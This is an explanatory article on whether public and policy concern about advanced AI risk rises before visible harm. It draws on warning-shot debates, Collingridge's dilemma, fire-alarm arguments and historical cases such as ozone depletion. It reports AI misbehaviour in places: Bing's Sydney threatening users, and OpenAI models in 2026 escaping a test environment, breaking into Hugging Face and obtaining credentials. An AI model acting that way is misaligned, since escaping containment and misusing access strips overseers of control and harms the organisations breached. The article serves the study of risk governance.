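# Public and policymaker awareness of advanced AI risks before visible harm

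## What it means to notice a risk before it does harm

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable AI systems cause large-scale harm, through misuse or by escaping human control. Misuse means a person uses a system to do harm, for instance by designing a virus or shutting down a power grid. Loss of control means a system acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. The term existential risk covers the worst outcomes, which are human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future.

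The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951, long before advanced AI existed, that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Since 2023, experts have signed open letters giving similar warnings. Others think this fear is mistaken. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a machine more intelligent than people would have no desire to preserve itself unless somebody programmed that desire in. Opinion polls cannot settle this dispute, because the level of public worry does not show whether the danger is real. But researchers can study who has noticed the warnings, and when, without first deciding who is right.

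The AI harms people have already seen differ from the risks of advanced AI. They include deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people, and biased decisions, in which software that sorts job applicants or loan requests treats one group worse than another. Victims of both can describe what happened to them, and investigators can examine the software involved. No AI system has yet caused harm on the scale that advanced AI risk refers to, so the case for taking that risk seriously rests on arguments, laboratory tests and much smaller incidents.

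A person who says that AI worries her may mean the technology in general or a specific danger it poses. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of opinion research, lists the varied and shifting meaning of "AI" among the field's basic difficulties. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage dangerous inventions, groups AI with cloning and nanotechnology as weakly defined technologies. Each name covers many activities, and people end up arguing for or against the whole category although the dangers within it differ in mechanism and severity.

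### From hearing of a risk to voting on it

People use "awareness" to mean at least five things: having heard of a risk, thinking it possible, worrying about it, ranking it above other problems, and acting or voting on it.

One evening Denise hears a radio interview with a scientist who thinks AI could wipe out humanity. In a loose sense, she is now aware of the risk. A stricter test is whether she would name it without prompting. If a pollster rings a week later and asks what could go wrong with AI, without listing any answers, she talks about scam calls in a cloned voice. When the pollster reads out "human extinction", she remembers the interview, so whether she counts as aware depends on whether the question mentions the risk.

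At first she dismisses it as something from a film. Then her brother-in-law, who writes software, mentions that he no longer reads all the code his AI tools produce. She decides that something like it could happen some day. If the pollster pressed her for a probability or a date, she would have trouble giving either.

A person can think a risk is possible without worrying about it. Pollsters count people as concerned if they say they are worried when asked, and Denise could accept that AI might cause harm but feel little about it, as most people do about asteroids. She could also feel uneasy about AI without believing any particular account of how it goes wrong. Dreksler and colleagues take this distinction from decades of research on attitudes. What people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. Their review also draws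 on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI, from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the questions deal with what people know and judge. Far fewer deal with feeling or behavior, so there is more evidence about the early steps than about the later ones, which matter most for policy.

Suppose Denise tells a pollster that she is very concerned about AI. Asked to rank the country's problems, she puts rent first, then her mother's insulin, then the schools, and AI ninth. Researchers use the term salience for how high an issue ranks among all the issues a person or a government could attend to. Her two answers are consistent, because she can be concerned about everything at once but has to choose when ranking. A whole electorate could likewise be worried about AI and occupied with other things.

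Acting is the last step and the hardest to interpret. In November Denise votes for a candidate who promises safety tests for AI models, but she chose him for his position on drug prices. Anyone who inferred her views on AI from her vote would get them wrong. It is also hard to find something to do. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered what people without money or influence are expected to do with their alarm (march, donate, call a representative, boycott a company?) and thought the path from worry to any of these was indirect.

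The steps need not come in order. A town that fights a data center over its water supply is acting on AI without considering extinction. The same five steps apply to policymakers, but their last step is a bill, a budget line or a power to inspect. A senator can have heard of the risk, believe in it and worry deeply about it, yet still spend the committee's time on farm prices.

Researchers describe two influences on public concern, agenda-setting and framing. Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about them. Two weeks of headlines might move AI from ninth to fourth on someone's list of important issues without changing their opinion of it. Framing is presenting an issue through one aspect of it, such as jobs, children or extinction. A campaigner could ask for the same law in one leaflet about teenagers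 and chatbots and another about the end of humanity, and the same person might sign only one of them.

### Visible harm and warning shots

Visible harm is damage that has already happened, that investigators can trace to the technology, and that non-specialists know about. A warning shot is an incident that does limited or no damage and that people take as a sign that a larger one could follow. So whether an event is a warning shot depends partly on how people interpret it.

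The essayist Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a passage that a commenter quotes beneath *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. After a near miss, one person may conclude that disaster came close, and another that the danger was overblown. Gwern's example was Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. People found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out. Engineers patched the behavior, people got used to it, and a repeat would have drawn little attention. Gwern thought this was to be expected, because an incident that does no harm will nearly always look feeble or amateurish.

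This is a good argument against anyone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot but will not say in advance what would count as one. It does not show that nobody ever changes their mind. The essay's author reports feeling such a jolt on first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, though the event did no damage and most people took ChatGPT for a clever toy. The author's explanation is that people need some prior picture of the danger to recognize an incident as a sign of it.

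Writers also disagree about how much damage an event can do and still count as a warning shot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay by advocates of an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, uses the term for events that could move society to act, often by causing harm short of extinction. Its examples include a pandemic, which Gwern's narrower definition would class as a disaster rather than a warning shot. The narrower definition is more useful for studying foresight, because if an event that kills thousands counts as a warning, almost any response counts as early.

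Harm can also be hard to trace to AI. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system that runs intensive-care machines lets several thousand patients die. The news emerges one hospital at a time. The national press first reports a power outage as the cause, another hospital blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. The harm is enormous, but under the definition above it isn't visible for months, if ever.

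A pandemic would be even harder to attribute to AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that the origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, and that proving AI had helped make a pathogen would take a further step. The proof might be in a company's chat records, but the company might not have kept them, might want to conceal them, or might have only fragments if the culprit used several accounts and models. The authors add that the political effect depends on the perceived cause, so an event could serve as a warning shot even if people wrongly blamed AI for it, and could fail to if they didn't recognize AI's role. This pessimism supports their conclusion that nobody should wait for a warning, but investigators of any opinion would face the same problems of evidence.

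The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, which end in an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which a series of connected disruptions wears down a society until it fails. Accumulative risks may have no particular date on which the harm becomes visible.

The line between a warning shot and visible harm was disputed again in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Kumari, in *Decoded*, the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Kahn and Forlini (2026) collected the first reactions in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. A policy expert called it "a clear warning shot", the head of a safety-testing firm said it had already done real-world harm, and a security researcher suspected an ordinary failure of control in OpenAI's laboratory.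 OpenAI later settled on "warning shot", as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*. By the definitions above, the incident can be both a small visible harm and a warning shot.

### Why the timing matters

Noticing a danger early rather than late matters mainly if the timing affects how well people can fix it. The standard argument that it does comes from David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980.

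Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. He claimed that these two conditions seldom hold together. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that in the early stages, when control is possible, not enough can be known about the harmful consequences to justify it, and that by the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". A shorter version of his, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

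Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in gasoline. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but by then changing the design and use of cars had become very hard. One reason is that other technologies come to depend on the first one, so that changing it means changing them too. Another, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses, is that a growing group of firms, workers and customers has an interest in keeping the technology as it is.

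Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would help. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, it does little harm while it lasts, and they can undo it at small expense. Croy objects that this advice still depends on the forecasting it was supposed to replace. Making decisions easier to correct costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because prediction comes in degrees. People in 1990 could foresee the consequences of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the gasoline car. This seems right, and it applies to AI. Nobody knows what systems much more capable than today's would do, but experiments on current models and incidents with them provide some information, and the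 practical question is how much a society is willing to do based on that information.

The historical record is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have controlled many dangers reasonably well, particularly when a new machine causes harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, or when a few competent organizations run the dangerous equipment, as in civil aviation. AI only partly fits this pattern. A few companies build the most capable models, which should make control easier, but the models have so many different uses that regulators may regulate the wrong thing.

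Regulation typically lags behind a technology and then catches up, which the article counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change occurs in the meantime. This condition probably holds for most AI harms. A legislature can, for example, ban a kind of deepfake after the first victims complain. The condition fails by definition for existential risk, because after extinction nobody is left to pass the law. There would be no equivalent of Collingridge's late stage, in which control is slow and expensive but still possible. Anyone who takes the risk seriously therefore has to act either on argument and partial evidence or on a warning shot that comes early enough and that people recognize as one.

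However large the danger is, it is therefore worth knowing whether concern about advanced AI rises before visible harm, and whether that concern influences policy while the technology is still easy to change.

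## Theory: arguments about whether people respond before the harm

Writers on AI have disagreed for at least a decade about whether people will respond in time. Some expect no useful response until it is too late. Others expect a strong one once the danger feels close, and political scientists who study disasters have found that a sudden shock often prompts governments to act. Some also worry that governments will overreact to a danger that may not exist. Few of these arguments rest on data about AI. They come from essays and from research on fires, oil spills and nuclear power, so it makes sense to treat them as predictions to check against polls and voting records.

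### Waiting for a fire alarm

In 2017 many AI researchers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks, was too distant for useful safety work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, replied to them in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that they were in effect waiting for an event after which everybody would know it was time to start, and that no such event would occur.

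He starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires in a room while smoke came through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Five of the eight groups of three never reported it, even when it made them cough. If each group member had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In another version, two of the three people were actors who pretended not to care, and only one of the ten real participants reported the smoke, according to the psychologists' account quoted in *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex 2008). The other nine rubbed their eyes, opened the window and carried on writing.

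Yudkowsky's explanation is that everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others react. A fire alarm ends this by creating what philosophers call common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. This works even though he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He cannot recall a real fire any of the times an alarm made him leave a building.

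He thinks there will be signs of danger from AI but no clear signal that it is time to act. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming, and people further from the work know less. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

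Skeptics can also explain away any achievement. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously because its methods were more general, but he admitted that anyone could say the same about Go. Leading researchers had published their own tests for when to worry. They would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when a system's intelligence still seemed magical to them. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies pay frontier researchers to do difficult things, so their work will feel difficult until AGI arrives.

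He once asked a panel of well-known researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of progress. His survey evidence for the same point is weaker. In a 2017 survey, researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do all occupations gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years, while others who were asked about "every task" gave a 50% chance within 44 years. A commenter on the essay observed that the first group had just estimated dates for several individual occupations and may have wanted their final answer to be later than all of them. If so, the gap would reflect carelessness or a wish to be consistent, rather than social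 pressure.

The essay's most pessimistic argument is what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country that protects its bank accounts with a nine-digit number that anyone can steal. He argues that it won't fix the system after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to react well would not have built the system. He likewise expects institutions that mishandle the present evidence about AI to mishandle the next piece.

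Yudkowsky's prediction allows for a general panic among the public, though he expects that a Hollywood film would set it off and that it would concern trivial dangers. A poll showing that most people fear AI would therefore not refute him. The prediction would fail if AI researchers came to agree on a sign that AGI was close and felt free to act on it.

So far the milestones support his view. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test and driving a car, and notes that machines have achieved them without wide agreement that AGI was near. *AI fire alarm scenarios* defines a fire alarm in a way that a survey could test, roughly as an event that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, an author of books on AI, sounded at the time of writing.

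### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who has run large surveys of machine learning researchers, answered in *Beyond fire alarms* that alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang, but participants whose companions were actors stayed seated. In another, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly once somebody in a vest told them to. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners apparently wanted to finish their meals.

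Grace thinks that alarms help in several smaller ways. They wake people up, make a room unpleasant to stay in, and let a nervous person leave by citing the rules or something else besides her own fear. Most of these effects can happen gradually and without an alarm. For people who find it awkward to say that AI frightens them, it is easier to mention that AI can write code, or that the median researcher in one of Grace's surveys put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%, and each such remark makes the next one easier.

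Grace argues that concern spreads as it does among friends who smell something odd. One asks casually whether anyone else has noticed, another sniffs and frowns, and a third gets up to look. Once a few people have left the building, they form a group and start to approve of each other's caution and look down on those still inside. Grace uses this to explain why so many people loudly fear things on very little evidence, which Yudkowsky's picture leaves out. She also lists dangers that people became cautious about without any single moment that made caution respectable, including damage to the ozone layer and early genetic engineering.

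She also has doubts about the smoke experiment. The participants who stayed put said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been embarrassed. They suggested steam, smog or a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. The smoke was harmless, so it isn't obvious that the groups judged worse than the individuals. Embarrassment also fails to explain an earlier study by Darley and Latané, in which participants heard what sounded like a seizure in another room and any other supposed listeners could not see them. A psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went to help within a minute, while 31% of those who thought four others were listening had gone to help by the time the seizure ended.

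*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites later evidence that bystanders often do intervene. In a meta-analysis, the presence of others did not hold people back in violent or dangerous emergencies and could make them more likely to step in. In a study of security-camera footage from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* makes the more cautious claim that danger weakens the bystander effect. In a street fight, however, everyone can see the attacker and the victim. Advanced AI risk is ambiguous, and nobody is sure how to respond to it, so the smoke experiment is the closer comparison, even though it is small and old.

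Because Grace thinks people build alarms, she suggests that they agree in advance on measurable thresholds for AI systems and on what should happen when a system crosses one. A company could also appoint someone like a fire warden, with the authority to stop a project. People don't look frightened when they write such a rule long before an emergency or when they later obey it.

The two writers agree more than their exchange suggests. Grace says that the ordinary process of escalating concern does not look "obviously up to the challenge", and in a footnote she suspects that with AI, the moment when people act together will come too late. They disagree mainly about whether concern builds gradually before then, which polls taken over several years can settle.

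### Forecasts that leave out the response

A forecaster who believes Yudkowsky may be showing what the philosopher Stefan Schubert had called "sleepwalk bias" a year earlier. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that people tend to forecast disasters as if nobody will act to prevent them. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and the fear that computers would crash at the start of 2000. He suggests that people do this because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because they confuse predictions, meaning what they would bet on, with warnings, meaning what will happen unless somebody acts.

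The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose an AI disaster has a 20% chance of happening if nobody responds, a serious response would halve that, and there is a 60% chance of such a response. The overall risk is then

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

The correct forecast here is 14%. Forecasters would say 20% if they left out the response, and 10% if they assumed it was certain.

Publishing the forecast can change how people respond. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* makes this point about forecasts that become less likely to come true as the stated risk rises. If the chance of a response is three times the published risk, a published figure of 20% produces the 60% chance above and an actual risk of 14%. If the forecaster then corrects the published figure to 14%, fewer people are alarmed, the chance of a response drops to 42%, and the actual risk goes back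 up to 15.8%. The published figure matches the actual risk only at about 15.4%.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate, because the forecast itself changes the risk. If a risk is 20% when governments do nothing and 10% when they act, and they act only on forecasts of 15% or more, then any forecast of 15% or more lowers the risk to 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%. The essay instead recommends conditional predictions, such as "20% if nobody acts, 10% if they do", which stay true whatever readers decide. This effect also makes past warnings hard to judge, because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong, or people may have acted on the warning and prevented it.

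Commenters on Schubert's essay pointed to disasters that people failed to prevent, such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. He replied that his claim was about the average. One commenter suggested collecting a representative sample of past predictions and checking how they turned out, which would be the proper test. The essay includes nothing like this, so the bias it describes is plausible but unmeasured.

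Schubert also lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster comes too fast for anyone to react.
- People can't tell whether it will happen, or can't observe it well. He names AGI as a possible case.
- Voters care more about immediate problems.
- The parties who would have to act are in conflict, or each hopes that the others will bear the cost.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than it looked.

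Advanced AI could meet all of these conditions, so someone can accept that people generally fail to account for the response and still expect a poor response to AI. Schubert adds that optimistic forecasts can also defeat themselves if they persuade people to relax.

Covid looked like a test of his idea. Early in March 2020, many members of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, expected governments to flounder while the virus spread almost unchecked, and one predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths. Behavioral scientists advising the British government were nearly certain that people would not comply enough with a strict lockdown. Martin (2020), in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, reviewed these forecasts a few months later and found that most underestimated how forcefully people would react. He called the reaction the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for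 "we who are about to die don't want to".

Martin describes the reaction as a brake that needs no foresight. People became careful when cases rose, with or without orders, and relaxed when cases fell, so in countries without a coordinated policy each infected person tended to infect about one other. Planning could improve on this, but the reaction limited the spread even where planning was poor. He imagines AI going the same way over a couple of years. People ignore the specialists and learn nothing from some smaller disasters. Then attitudes change suddenly, for no obvious reason, and governments ban further development either just before the crisis or just after it is too late.

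He concedes that the brake would not have held against a far more contagious virus, that people have old instincts about disease that they may lack about software, and that they need to be able to see how dangerous things currently are. Perhaps the most serious objection came from a commenter, who argued that isolating yourself during a pandemic protects you as well as others, while staying at home does not protect anyone from an AI system that has escaped control. Another commenter doubted that a late ban would last, because better algorithms would keep making AI more capable even if developers got no more computing power.

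*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, also from 2020, draws a gloomier lesson from the same months. Many people were still calling the virus overblown in March, so anyone who acted in time had to act before a consensus formed and risk looking hysterical. Its author expects the same with AI, even if progress is gradual. This is consistent with what Martin found, because the response was both late and strong. Whether a late response to AI would be good enough depends on how fast the danger grows, which nobody knows.

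### Response after a shock

A commenter on Martin's essay endorsed the theory that change happens only in a crisis, when leaders adopt whatever policies are already available. Political scientists have developed this idea in more detail, and they are less sure that change requires a crisis.

The economist Anthony Downs described how public attention rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

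1. A problem exists, and experts or interest groups worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly if it tries.
3. People realize what a solution would cost, in money and in sacrifices by those who benefit from things as they are.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened, others are bored, and another issue is entering its second stage.
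5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs that governments set up earlier often remain.

Downs thought the cycle applied mostly to problems that don't hurt the majority directly, that come from arrangements many people benefit from, and that stop being exciting. The fourth stage, when public interest declines, is a reason to doubt that alarm about AI will grow steadily. The fifth stage matters just as much for policy, because a law or inspectorate created during a burst of attention has lasting effects even after the public loses interest.

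John Kingdon studied the same process inside government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport. He found that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints or a sudden event. Specialists develop proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. Politics changes as elections bring in new people and the national mood shifts. A policy window, or chance to act, opens when a problem becomes pressing or politics changes. Somebody with energy and connections must then join a problem, a proposal and a favorable political moment before the window closes. Windows close quickly because the event may fade, the key official may leave, or it may turn out that nobody has a workable proposal.

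Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The event does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Birkland found that such an event has little effect unless organized groups are ready to use it. Hurricanes had no body of advocates comparable to environmental groups, which had years of arguments prepared when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. Congress passed a long-stalled oil pollution law the following year.

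Birkland's definition includes warning shots, since an event only has to reveal a possible harm. Kingdon's policy windows can open without a disaster, for instance after an election or when an old law comes up for renewal. So neither theory shows that people must suffer before governments act. Researchers who start with disasters and then look for laws will also miss the dangers that officials dealt with quietly beforehand.

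These theories fit sudden AI risks better than gradual ones. An AI system's attack on a power grid could be a focusing event, but a slow loss of human control over many small decisions, of the kind Kasirzadeh calls accumulative, might never produce one.

### Which risks frighten people

Whether an event alarms people depends partly on the kind of danger it seems to involve. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarizes a decade of research on this. Researchers asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on a list of qualities, and found that the ratings clustered into two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears them. Unfamiliarity covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to do harm. Dread mattered more, and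 the higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted strict regulation, whereas experts' ratings followed the number of deaths per year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

The possibility of AI escaping human control seems to score high on both factors, which suggests that people could fear it before it had hurt anyone. But the AI that people use for tasks such as drafting emails and doing homework is familiar and voluntary, and Slovic's later work found that people who see large benefits in a technology tend to rate its risks as low. Some psychologists would add that people avoid thinking about death, which also makes alarm about extinction less likely. The ratings also come from people who were given a list of hazards, so they are weak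 evidence of how aware people are without prompting.

Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals of what is to come. A train crash can kill many passengers without changing how people think about trains, while a much smaller accident in a poorly understood system can alarm a whole country. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody but brought enormous costs for the nuclear industry. This conflicts with Gwern's view that a harmless incident will nearly always look feeble. Whether such an incident alarms people probably depends on whether they already see the system as mysterious and powerful. The threats made by Bing's chatbot seemed silly in 2023, but a similar threat might be taken seriously if people knew the system could break into computers.

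Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues built this into a broader account in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). Scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends pass on news of a hazard, and each of them selects, simplifies and interprets it. The reaction can then have effects, such as falling sales, lawsuits and new rules, that reach well beyond the people the original event harmed. The same process can also reduce concern about a risk, as with indoor radon, a radioactive gas that causes many lung cancers but worries few people. The framework's main weakness is that researchers can describe almost any reaction afterwards as amplification or attenuation, but find it much harder to predict which will occur.

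### The cost of acting early

The arguments above are about people reacting too late, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry more about governments reacting to the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because organizations have to adapt it to each use and are slow to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, people will see many of the early harms and have time to correct them, much as they did with earlier technologies. Society could then survive waiting until Collingridge's late stage to act, although making changes at that point would be expensive.

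In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could help to find out. They object to drastic measures that assume the answer. They mainly criticize nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful models to a few approved developers. They argue that it would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would leave society dependent on a few systems whose failure would affect everyone, so it could increase the risks it is meant to reduce. They prefer resilience, which includes better defenses against misuse, systems for reporting incidents, and more technical expertise in government.

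Brownstone's opinion piece *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* raises a cruder version of this worry about Covid. It complains that governments used worst-case models to justify unprecedented restrictions, which then became long-term policy. The piece mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it, but it does show that some people saw the strong reaction Martin found reassuring as a disaster in itself.

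Defenders of early action usually appeal to some form of the precautionary principle. Governments adopted the best-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle has particular force for existential risk, because proof might come only with the catastrophe itself. If the response in the earlier example did cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it would be worth up to a tenth of whatever society stood to lose.

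Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the numbers, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes, and no agreed theory, from which to calculate a 20% risk. They would also dispute the assumption that the response helps. If a hasty restriction raised the risk from 20% to 22%, the same calculation would count against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulation has risks too, so a strict rule against taking any risk would forbid both regulating and not regulating. He accepted a narrower principle for catastrophic dangers, provided that people also weigh the drawbacks of the precautions.

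The disagreement is smaller for some policies than for others. Requiring companies to report incidents is cheap, easy to reverse and useful whoever is right. A worldwide halt to AI development is none of these, and whether it makes sense depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. The evidence has also changed since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. More than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That incident makes it harder to assume that developers can reliably contain their systems, though it doesn't show that a catastrophe is coming.

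### What each argument predicts

The precautionary principle is a claim about what people ought to do, so evidence about public opinion can't confirm or refute it. The other arguments imply predictions about how people will behave, though some were proposed without specifying what would prove them wrong.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
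| No fire alarm (Yudkowsky) | Experts keep disputing every sign of AGI, and institutions that ignored earlier warnings mishandle new ones | Experts agree on a sign well before AGI exists, and institutions act on it |
| Gradual escalation (Grace) | Concern rises in steps as evidence builds up and more people speak openly, possibly along political lines | Concern stays flat for years, or changes only after a single event |
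| Sleepwalk bias (Schubert) | Governments and companies do more to prevent disaster than forecasters expected | Forecasts that assumed little response prove accurate |
| Late, strong reaction (Martin) | Long indifference, then a sudden shift to strict measures once the danger feels close | People see the danger as close and still do little |
| Focusing events and policy windows (Birkland, Kingdon) | New laws follow incidents or political changes, where advocates have proposals ready | Major laws pass with no such opening, or incidents produce laws without organized advocates |
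| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Alarm about AI peaks and fades as the costs of action become clear, leaving some institutions behind | Attention stays high for years after people understand the costs |
| Dread and amplification (Slovic, Kasperson and colleagues) | People fear loss of control more than everyday AI harms, and minor incidents cause major alarm | People who hear about loss of control shrug, and incidents have little effect beyond their victims |
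| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Harms appear gradually, and ordinary regulation catches up with them | A severe harm arrives too suddenly for anyone to correct course |

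## Past cases: warnings heeded and ignored before the damage

Governments have been warned about many other dangers, and they acted on some before anyone could identify a victim. Seven cases show how much their responses varied.

| Danger | Who warned | What people could see before governments acted | Time from warning to policy | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Two chemists, in 1974 | Nothing before the US aerosol ban; a hole over Antarctica before the global treaty | 4 years to the ban, 13 to the treaty | Modest, because substitutes existed or were within reach |
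| Recombinant DNA | The biologists doing the work, in 1974 | Nothing | 2 years | Delayed experiments and special laboratories |
| Asteroid impacts | Geologists and astronomers, from 1980 | A comet hitting Jupiter in 1994 | 18 years | A few million dollars a year |
| Year 2000 bug | Programmers, from the 1970s | Minor faults and failed tests | About 25 years | Perhaps $300 billion worldwide |
| Asbestos | British factory inspectors, in 1898 | Sick and dying workers | 33 years to British dust rules, 101 to a British ban | Giving up a cheap, useful material |
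| Climate change | Climate scientists, prominently from 1979 | Gradual warming and hot summers | 13 years to a treaty, 18 to binding targets for rich countries | Changing how whole economies use energy |
| Pandemics | Public health experts, especially after SARS in 2003 | Smaller outbreaks | Plans within a few years, with large gaps in 2020 | Small budgets that show no return in most years |

### Acting before anyone was hurt

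In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. As NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* explains, CFCs are so inert that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in two steps:

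Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs isn't used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Some CFCs stay in the air for more than a century. If governments had waited for obvious damage, the gases already in the air would have kept causing more damage for decades.

The United States banned CFCs as spray propellants in 1978, before anyone had observed ozone loss from them. The European Community followed with a voluntary limit on production in 1979, according to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Both steps were fairly cheap, since manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) also credits the lawyer Alan Miller, whose petition pushed the US Environmental Protection Agency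 into a plan to protect the ozone layer long before the science was certain. Miller advised on that paper, so it is not an independent judgment of his role.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 global treaty that committed countries to cutting CFC production, is a more disputed example of foresight. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. The European Environment Agency (2003) wrote that the discovery of this ozone hole triggered the international measures. The Open University points out that countries agreed to the treaty before anyone had evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and that some of the negotiators say the hole played little part.

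The dates are consistent with both accounts. Twenty countries signed a framework agreement in Vienna two months before Farman's team published, so diplomats were already at work, but the agreement did not require cuts in CFCs. The aerosol ban is better evidence that governments can act on theory alone, because it came seven years before anyone reported an ozone hole.

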